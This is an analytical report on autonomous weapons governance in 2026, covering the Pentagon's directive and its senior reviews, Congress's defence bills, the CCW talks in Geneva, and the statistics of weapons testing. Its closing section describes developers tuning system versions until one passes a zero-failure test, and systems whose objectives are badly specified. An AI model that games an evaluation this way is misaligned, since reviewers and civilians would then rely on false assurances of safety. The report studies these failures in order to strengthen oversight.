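In March 2019, more than six years after Carter signed the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* contrasts this with 2023, when officials repeatedly refused to discuss particular weapons with the outlet. In August 2023, one senior expert said the process had started but details were "not unclassified".

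The figure of zero in 2019 could mean that no American service wanted to develop a weapon that needed the review. It could also mean that the exemptions were broad, or that designers kept an operator selecting targets, at least on paper, to avoid asking three senior officials for permission. The 2023 version set up a working group that advises developers on whether a weapon needs the review. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, described it to DefenseScoop as a clearing house. If a developer changes a design after talking to the group, there may be no public record of the change.

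Congress should know more than the public. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a law for the 2025 fiscal year requires annual reports to the defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A law for the following year requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of any waiver, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. They point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if it extends the waiver beyond the expected duration, so one granted for an emergency could last for years.

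Human Rights Watch welcomed the 2012 directive as, in effect, the first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but objected to the waiver and to the directive's limited scope, which left out the CIA. It called the 2023 version an inadequate response and wanted a treaty instead. The word "moratorium" overstated the restriction, since senior officials could approve such weapons from the start. The objection about scope is still correct, because the directive applies only within the Pentagon.

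Horowitz has defended the directive both while in government and since leaving. Before the 2023 reissue, he told Breaking Defense that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound and that it had set out a very responsible way to bring autonomy into weapons. In 2026, he told NOTUS that he had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology, and that he was not very worried about a rewrite because the military would put reliability first.

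Soldiers have good reason to distrust a weapon that might turn on them, and the directive's rules on testing are more demanding than anything in Article 36. But armies had reasons to want a reliable M85 too, and they still trusted an estimate of its failure rate that was far too low. A munition can also be very reliable at finding tanks but bad at sparing ambulances, and the crew that launches it would notice that flaw much later than a failure to find tanks. Horowitz also sees a role for Congress, which he thinks could usefully put into law that a human makes the decision to use force.

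### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth put speed first. Basumallik and colleagues quote his line that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here may mean agreement among officials rather than the behaviour of AI systems, but either way Hegseth was asking staff to accept more risk in return for speed.

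The Pentagon also told AI companies that month to allow "any lawful use" of their products, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February the company refused to drop these limits, arguing in part that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

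The Pentagon has a fair argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its forces fight. A supplier that can forbid a use can also change its mind in the middle of a war. Anthropic's argument about reliability does not depend on who should be in charge. The maker of a model may know of weaknesses that the buyer does not, and a ban in a contract is one crude way to pass on that knowledge.

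Without limits in the contract, more depends on the weapons review and the directive. Neither rules out fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon may build if its lawyers find them lawful and three officials agree. If Claude only summarises files for a planner, it probably falls outside the directive, as Maven seems to.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. Basumallik and colleagues quote its two aims, to keep up with "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command". The memorandum also ordered a procurement review within 120 days so that the most advanced models from several companies could be put into use quickly.

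An annual review makes sense because the policy's first two versions were more than ten years apart. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date in six months.

DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, sent Hegseth a letter in June raising concerns about the "compressed" timetable for the rewrite. He asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026). He wanted to know how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm" (Gallego (2026)). Buchan lists this kind of adversarial attack among the obstacles to reviewing AI. Here, an enemy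 might also want the mistake more than the military gain, because a massacre by an American drone could lead to the United States losing its bases. Gallego had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter.

Tan still described the update as pending on 24 July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine. The Pentagon could have changed the directive without announcing it. Since the 2024 fiscal year, the law has required it to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, but it does not have to tell anyone else.

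### A smaller testing office and a new command

The Pentagon could weaken the directive without changing its text. Its 2027 budget request would cut the operational testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Under the directive, this office oversees realistic testing standards for autonomous weapons, decides what data the services collect after the first operational trials, and directs the testing of new operating states. With a third of its funding, the office would have to leave more of this work to the services that want the weapons. Testing after updates never ends, so it seems likely to suffer most.

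Meanwhile the number of weapons to test is likely to grow. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the timetable in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. If it doesn't pass a law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

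The command's task is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly. A Senate staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the committee's bill would also give the command some authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment. One headquarters could then decide it needs a weapon, buy it, test it and use it. The 2023 directive was not quite written for this arrangement. It makes the services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for testing autonomous weapons, arranging their legal reviews and submitting the weapons for approval, while other operational commands mainly have duties about use. The senior review would still apply to the new command's weapons, but a rewritten directive would need to specify who does the work before that review.

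### The bills in Congress

Congress could take some of these choices away from the Pentagon by writing them into law. Both chambers put rules on military AI into their versions of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Its text on autonomy largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The comparison below relies on the Arms Control Association, Basumallik and colleagues, and a list of provisions from the House Armed Services Committee.

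| | Senate committee's text | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Review process | Makes the directive's existing process law | Orders the Pentagon to update its policy within a year of the act |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with means to supervise, intervene and take manual control | Procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force |
| Testing | Sets criteria; the operational testing office must make sure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions | Apparently left to the updated policy |
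| Records of target selection | Systems must keep the data and logic behind each selection | Apparently no requirement |
| Incidents | A central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities |

The Senate text is much stronger than the House text, because a future defence secretary could not drop the review by signing a new directive. But, as NOTUS points out, it repeats the phrase about human judgement without explaining what that would mean in practice. It also does not mention the waiver, so lawyers could argue about whether it would survive, and it gives more work to the testing office that the Pentagon wants to shrink. The House text would do more to establish who is answerable after a bad strike, because it requires procedures for identifying them.

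The requirement to keep records may be the most useful provision, because a sensor that picks the wrong vehicle leaves no dud for investigators to count. A stored image of the bus, with a note that the software classed it as a military vehicle, would let someone find the mistake afterwards. The requirement for "logic" is harder to meet, because a neural network does not produce a readable reason for its choice. The repository would also help, because it covers unintended behaviour as well as breakdowns. It could therefore include a system that worked as built, if somebody noticed and reported the problem.

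Senators also introduced separate bills in June. Mark Kelly's bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 4682*, 2026) would set requirements for human judgement, and the committee adopted substantial parts of it. Adam Schiff's bill (U.S. Senate, *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, 2026) concerns design and safety. Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee's draft only bars it from deciding to launch or detonate them. Another bill before the U.S. Congress lists AI behaviour and incidents that would have to be reported to the Pentagon, including "unauthorized autonomous action".

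The defence bill then ran into disputes that had little to do with autonomous weapons. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its version, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats blocked it in protest against the war with Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. House Republicans also arranged to attach a contested voter identification bill, which had already stalled in the Senate (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

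By 18 September, House and Senate negotiators were about to start work on a joint text, and POGO expected that the Senate might send them its committee's draft without a full Senate vote. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for strong rules in the final bill. Congress does not appear to have passed a final bill by early December, so the review process, the testing criteria and the incident repository remain proposals.

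## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The Pentagon's directive applies only to the US defence department, which can rewrite it. Governments have been discussing common rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In September 2026 they agreed on a list of elements for a possible instrument, and in November they gave themselves until 2028 to develop the instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

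Much of the argument has been about how far to rely on weapons reviews. Some governments think existing law is enough if each state applies it to its own weapons. Others think reviews that each state conducts alone and in secret cannot settle what all states are allowed to do.

### From informal talks to eleven principles

The parties held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a history of the talks. At a review conference in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which was open to every party and began work in 2017.

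Legal reviews appealed to governments that did not want new law, because a state could recommend them without giving up any weapons or letting outsiders inspect them. The ICRC, which later called for a treaty, had been urging states to review their weapons for years, so both sides could support a principle about reviews.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Principle (e) restates the review duty in nearly the same words as Article 36, but begins "in accordance with States' obligations under international law".

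Those opening words made the principle easy to accept, because parties to Additional Protocol I could read it as a reminder of Article 36 and the United States could read it as adding nothing to its own policy. The principle doesn't specify what reviewers should test, when they should review a weapon again or whether they should share the result. Still, it put reviews into a text that the United States, Israel and Türkiye accepted, although none of them has joined the Protocol.

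### The rolling text

In 2023 the parties asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks, so delegates called it the rolling text. The group met formally for ten days a year.

Human control was the most contentious issue. An early version of the rolling text, quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), called for "control with regard to weapon systems". By September 2025 the phrase was "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegates were arguing about its meaning, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes. In March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care"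 instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations rejected this as too weak to protect civilians. A commander who sincerely trusted a bad system would arguably meet the US standard.

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The table compares an earlier draft, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), with the drafts that delegates discussed in the final week.

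| Subject | December 2025 | Last week of talks, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited systems | No use of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires; no making or transferring of weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Bans on use stayed; the chair deleted the paragraph on making and transferring |
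| Human judgement and control | Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks; a way to switch off or neutralise the weapon | Stayed, with a list of measures |
| Predictability | Those responsible should be able to anticipate the effects | The system should also be predictable, reliable and traceable, with weaker wording on explainability |
| Testing | Should include "realistic simulations" | Stayed, but the chair proposed dropping "realistic" |
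| Bias | Measures against bias in data and against operators trusting the machine too much | Stayed |
| Changes after deployment | Review of changes with a "significant impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its effects | Stayed, with a dispute over how large a change must be |
| Legal review | States "should" review | States "must" review |

Delegates were still changing the wording on the last evening, so the adopted report may differ in detail. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

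Most of the prohibitions repeat existing law. The Lieber Institute, introducing an article on the final report, says the report does little more than reiterate humanitarian law. The ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit is still useful, because reviewers can use it to decide what evidence to ask for. The United States objected that other paragraphs already covered this ban and that it would create a new prohibition. These objections are in tension, but lawyers tend to assume that every paragraph of a text adds something, so they might read a redundant paragraph as a new prohibition.

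Under the deleted paragraph, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for training and countermeasures. Türkiye argued that humanitarian law governs the use of weapons and bans manufacture only in treaties on particular weapons, such as chemical ones. That is accurate for most of the law. But without the paragraph, the elements no longer specify what should happen when a reviewer finds a weapon unlawful in all circumstances. The ICRC argues that a state must then halt the purchase, and the paragraph would have put that view in a text accepted by governments that have not joined the Protocol.

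### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Hours before the report's adoption, the chair stated for the record that the group understood its definition to depend on what a system "is capable of doing", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The group had considered definitions based on a system's design purpose or main function but had not adopted them.

Under the Geneva definition, a weapon that can choose its own targets is autonomous even if the Pentagon intends to use it only on targets an operator has picked. The Pentagon's directive exempts such a weapon. The Geneva definition also avoids the problem with the laser treaty, where a reviewer has to find out what the designers wanted, because it depends on what a system is able to do, which an engineer can test.

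The definition excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. The chair explained that this means, for example, a particular formation that personnel have identified. The phrase does not cover a category within which the system decides what to attack. The loitering munition in the earlier example searches for military vehicles in general, so it falls under this definition, as it does under the Pentagon's.

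Decision-support software such as Maven generally falls outside it, because a human formally chooses each target. A state can therefore follow all the elements without reviewing the program that drew up its target list, unless it treats that program as a means of warfare under Article 36.

### The paragraph on legal reviews

The December 2025 version of the review paragraph listed legal reviews among the things that states should do "in addition to their legal obligations", although more than 170 states are already legally required to review weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, asked in its statement *Box IV* (2026) for that phrase to be removed so that the whole section could become binding.

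By the last week, the paragraph on legal reviews used the word "must". Its first part followed Article 36 and encouraged states to voluntarily share their review practices. Its second part extended reviews to later changes in a weapon. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate.

The American delegate objected to "must" and to the idea of reviews "across the life cycle", and wanted to return to principle (e) and its reference to "new" weapons. Türkiye also wanted "should", and asked why a text for all states should borrow wording from a treaty that some had never joined. In a later United Nations transcript, Ukraine replied that membership of the Protocol is a poor guide to which states review weapons, because some states outside it have effective procedures and some members have none. Ukraine concluded that reviews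 are an "emerging standard" of international law.

Ukraine is right about the facts, but they only weakly support its conclusion, because so few parties to the Protocol are known to review their weapons.

Türkiye eventually accepted "must" after putting on record its understanding that each state would carry out the reviews "in accordance with its own obligations" and that the text created no new obligations. On that reading, the paragraph commits a state that is not party to the Protocol to little more than principle (e) did in 2019.

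The part about later changes is new, because Article 36 does not mention software updates. Pakistan's delegate said that reviewing changes matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia thought the sentence was unnecessary, arguing that a proper legal review already covers changes. The United Arab Emirates wanted reviews only after changes with a "substantial" impact, so that minor ones would not trigger them automatically. Belgium and Mexico had doubts about that word, and Britain preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to people who do legal reviews.

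The American alternative would have made more difference than any of these adjectives. It called for a review if a change could make the weapon unlawful in all circumstances, or could "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used". In the earlier example, an army retrained its munition for winter and the new software began to mark white ambulances as military vehicles. Under the chair's wording, an engineer who sees the test results can tell that the change affects how the munition identifies targets, and can send it to the lawyers. Under the American wording, whoever decides whether to ask for a review would first have to judge whether the errors limit where forces may lawfully use the munition, which is most of the work of a review.

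Britain thought the main value of the paragraph was the voluntary exchange of practice, which could build confidence in the standards that different countries apply. An exchange could help governments that have no review procedure and want to copy one, but it would not reveal much about particular weapons. The December text already made allowance for national security and commercial secrets, and Türkiye added on the last day that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. So Britain could explain how it reviews a drone without disclosing the drone's error rates.

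### Testing and predictability

Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that in January 2026, participants in an online consultation noticed that the draft no longer included predictability, traceability and reliability. The chair later put them back and added explainability.

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of these terms, arguing that states cannot demand human judgement and accountability while dropping the conditions that make them possible. It reasoned that a commander has to judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful. That judgement is possible only if the system's behaviour is predictable, and useful only if the system reliably behaves as predicted. After a bad strike, investigators need to be able to trace and explain what happened in order to establish who was responsible.

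Russia had objected earlier in the debate that nobody had defined the terms. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. Britain partly agreed, and pointed out that "traceable" in computing usually refers to reconstructing a system's data and decisions, not to identifying the officer in charge.

The chair had removed "adequately" from before "predictable and reliable". Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for a system that learns, and Australia, France and Singapore also wanted a qualifier. They are surely right that no weapon is perfectly predictable, but "adequately" lets each state decide for itself what is adequate, much as the Pentagon decides which levels of human judgement are "appropriate".

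The American delegate went further and said that humanitarian law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system. The law concerns a weapon's effects, and soldiers have always used weapons whose workings they could not explain. But they had long experience of how rifles and shells behave. An army may have no such experience of a trained neural network in the conditions it is about to meet, so the people who approve the weapon need another reason to expect it to work as intended. The United States did offer wording under which states would test reliability, including how well a weapon identifies targets, as long as the text tied this to existing rules on attacks.

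The new draft of 3 September kept predictability, reliability and traceability but gave explainability a lower place, which Chile said it regretted, according to another United Nations transcript. This may be the least harmful of the concessions. An army can test whether a munition behaves predictably, but engineers often cannot say why a neural network chose one vehicle rather than another. A firm requirement for explainability would probably have led states to accept very superficial explanations.

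The chair wanted to prevent armies from testing weapons in battle, so the draft referred to simulations. He then proposed removing the word "realistic" because delegates could not agree on what it meant. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted it back. Ukraine said that a simulation should reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain asked for simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might be enough.

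The M85 bomblet's record supports Ukraine's view, because it did much worse in Lebanon than in careful tests on flat gravel. But "realistic" may not be the best word. The loitering munition's test pictures could all have been realistic, but they showed too few civilian columns to represent a road full of refugees. The ICRC suggested a reference to representativeness, which Mexico was ready to accept.

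A related paragraph would require states to set up internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. Russia called this interference in domestic affairs and wanted it deleted, and the United States wanted "should" instead of "must". Pakistan answered that the mechanisms were internal and that each state could design its own. The paragraph matters for weapons reviews because reviewers cannot correct a wrong approval unless they learn what the weapon did in service.

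### Are existing law and national reviews enough?

Russia has been the firmest opponent of new rules. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He added that such weapons could reduce harm and that states should decide for themselves how humans control them. The United States is more willing to discuss details but has also resisted binding rules.

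The case for this position is reasonable. The law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, whoever or whatever picks the target. Autonomous weapons range from guns that defend ships against missiles to drones that hunt for vehicles near a town, so a reviewer with test data on one weapon can judge it much better than a diplomat can judge the whole range. A treaty written now might also forbid a system that would have spared civilians. Reviews can start at once, whereas a treaty takes years and binds only the states that join.

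The ICRC does not dispute that reviews are useful, but it argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that existing law "does not provide all the answers", and that common rules would give developers clarity and save them from costly redesigns. Austria warned the same preparatory meeting about a "myriad of national approaches". Existing law sets no acceptable error rate, so one country's lawyers can approve a drone that another's would reject. Because most reviews are secret, the two countries may never find out that they disagree. Many parties to the Protocol probably do not review weapons at all.

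This reply is strong against anyone who says current reviews are enough, but weaker against a government that wants to improve them first, as Britain apparently does. Even so, after twelve years of talks, states have agreed on only one step towards common reviews, a voluntary exchange.

The ICRC proposes banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricting the rest. One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC usually describes as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This ban is broader than the draft's ban on effects that users cannot anticipate, because users must also be able to understand and explain the effects. A system with good test results could therefore be banned if nobody knew why the results were good.

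Such a ban is attractive in principle, but someone would have to decide what "sufficiently" means for each weapon. That would be the same national reviewer, working in the same secrecy from the same test reports. The ban would change the question the reviewer has to answer and put the burden on those who want the weapon, but it would not provide better evidence. Russia and the United States can fairly say that such a treaty would depend on reviews as much as existing law does. The treaty could still be useful, because a reviewer who has to show that a weapon is predictable will ask for more than one who only has to find no clear breach.

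The ICRC's other proposed ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, would be easier to apply. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would forbid any weapon triggered by the presence or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. This resembles the Ottawa treaty's rule on mines. A reviewer could often check compliance by looking at what the software searches for, without judging how well it performs. The ICRC argues that a machine would have to recognise wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which that would not risk serious mistakes.

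It also wanted to limit the remaining weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carried troops in the morning may be civilian again by the time a weapon finds it. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but the draft report of July 2026 left it out. No draft has contained the ban on targeting people. Neither rule would have stopped the munition in the earlier example, because its designers built it to find military vehicles and believed that it did.

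That disappointed the groups that wanted a treaty, but they still supported the text. The ICRC called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt it as it stood or strengthen it. Norway described the draft of 3 September as a "razor-thin" landing zone for agreement. Norway had hoped for much more and would have found a weaker text hard to support.

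### The Review Conference of November 2026

In its report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, the group recommended that the parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Austria said another round of discussion would solve nothing and that the conference should open treaty negotiations. China asked only for a mutually acceptable mandate.

Two proposals were under consideration by October, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Seven countries from different regions suggested 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks.

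The UN General Assembly has added some pressure by passing a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed that December, affirms that human rights law applies to these weapons as well as humanitarian law, which matters if police forces ever acquire them. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for the latest resolution. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding.

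The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations carried on informally to get around the veto. Drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States then proposed five more years of talks, on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

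Negotiators announced a deal at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and the expert group will report in 2028. The deal keeps Schialer's deadline but not his draft protocol, and according to Politico the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. It still goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only "elements" of an instrument.

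Press reports described this outcome differently. Stanciuc wrote that the talks failed to agree on rules, while CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) leads with the agreement, though it too calls the result watered down. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their demands in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

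### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and journalists have published several counts of support, which measure different things:

| What the states supported | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating on the basis of the rolling text | 42 | September 2025 | Automated Decision Research |
| The same | Over 70, including 66 CCW parties | August 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
| A legally binding instrument | 130 | August 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
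| A legally binding instrument, counted halfway through the Review Conference | 98 | November 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
| The General Assembly committee's resolution | 163 | October 2026 | Løvold |

The first figure is for a joint statement that Brazil read out, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots. The August figures come from the campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), and the later figure comes from its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The higher number includes every country that had ever expressed support, whether or not it belongs to the CCW, so the fall from 130 to 98 probably does not mean that 32 governments changed their minds.

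The September report had wider backing than any of these positions, at least formally. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus on it. But consensus means only that no state objected, and a few hours before the adoption Türkiye said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

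Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and a negotiating conference must follow if a majority agrees. By the campaign's count, 66 states were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. They could have called a conference, since a majority of the 128 parties is 65.

They have not done so, and states that are ready to negotiate inside the usual forum may not be ready to force a vote. The four governments that gave way on the last night evidently preferred a vague mandate that included the major military powers to a clear one without them. Canada made the opposite choice over landmines and got a ban that those powers never joined. A conference under Article 8 would be open to every state, and Russia could not stop it from meeting but could refuse to attend.

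## Which alignment failures a weapons review could detect

The elements agreed in Geneva leave testing of autonomous weapons to each state. A national reviewer usually gets a technical description, a statement of the weapon's purpose and a test report with figures for accuracy and failures. Whether a reviewer could detect an alignment failure from this evidence depends on the kind of failure and the kind of system. A small classifier that sorts vehicles into military and civilian can go wrong in fewer ways than a language model that summarises intelligence files.

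### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers try a weapon's software on 3,000 independent cases and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of that result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent, which could still mean up to about ten errors in 10,000 engagements.

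*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, gives the general formula. If no failures occur, testers need at least −ln(α)/p trials, where p is the error rate they want to rule out and α is the risk they accept of passing a system that is actually that bad. For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so testers need about 3/p trials. The paper puts fatal accidents caused by human drivers at no more than about one per 250 million kilometres. To show that a car does no worse, testers would have to drive it about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident.

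The 0.1 per cent bound assumes that the 3,000 cases are independent. If they are pictures from 30 drone flights over the same few roads, the system may succeed on every picture from a flight or fail on every one. In the worst case the testers have only 30 independent results, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious bounds for this situation.

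A reviewer also needs to know how many versions the developers tried. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have adjusted a system so that it will pass. Even without adjustment, if a company tests 20 versions on 3,000 new cases each, and every version has an error rate of 0.1 per cent, on average one will pass without an error by luck, and a report on that version alone would show no errors.

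The total number of tests can also obscure how few covered a particular kind of object. The tests of the loitering munition in the earlier example included only ten civilian vehicles in columns. Even if the munition had got all ten right, its error rate on such vehicles could have been as high as 26 per cent, at the same 95 per cent confidence level.

Researchers have tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size by extrapolating from test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, then uses the ten highest probabilities to predict the worst cases among far more questions. A similar method might work for a classifier that outputs a confidence score. But the forecast depends heavily on which ten questions happened to score highest.

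All these calculations assume that service conditions match test conditions and that the system behaves the same way in both. Careful tests in Norway measured a failure rate of about 1 per cent for the M85 bomblet, but that rate did not hold in Lebanon.

### A badly specified objective

Developers sometimes give a system the wrong instructions. A system that follows them will do well on the developers' measure of success while doing something the army does not want. More tests against that measure will not reveal the problem, but a reviewer may find it by reading the instructions.

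The US Army's Patriot air defence system provides a real case, although programmers wrote the relevant rules by hand and the system had no learned goal. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's screen had shown the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's operators sent the automatic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, got no reply and fired.

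The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributory factors, including very broad criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based the criteria on the many types of these missiles available worldwide. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

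The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. A reply from this equipment would have prevented the shot. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. The US military's investigation found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

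The failed transponder was an ordinary breakdown, but the classification software correctly applied its criteria to an aircraft that met them. The problem there was a badly specified objective, which a reviewer could have found beforehand. Engineers could have run recorded flights of friendly aircraft through the criteria, with the identification signal switched off, and counted how many were classified as missiles.

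However, a lawyer might not have asked for this, because the rule of distinction protects civilians, not an army's own pilots or those of its allies. But the same criteria could also have misclassified an airliner with a failed transponder, which would have been a reason to ask.

### Several systems acting together

After the Tornado was shot down, some Patriot units wanted an extra check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned the launchers to ready. In early April this arrangement contributed to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 and the death of its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

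John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, described the sequence in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

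The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024) gives a different account, in which one battery mistook the jet's radar signature for a missile, a second battery independently made the same mistake, and the command centre authorised the launch of two interceptors. The accounts disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. Hawley's probably deserves more weight because he investigated the shootdowns for the Army. The second battery's report matters either way because it made the threat look confirmed.

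Two reports are much better than one only if their errors are independent. If two radars each produce a false track one time in 1,000, independently, both will do so at once one time in a million. If the same interference affects both, they may do so nearly one time in 1,000. An officer who sees two reports can't tell whether their errors are independent.

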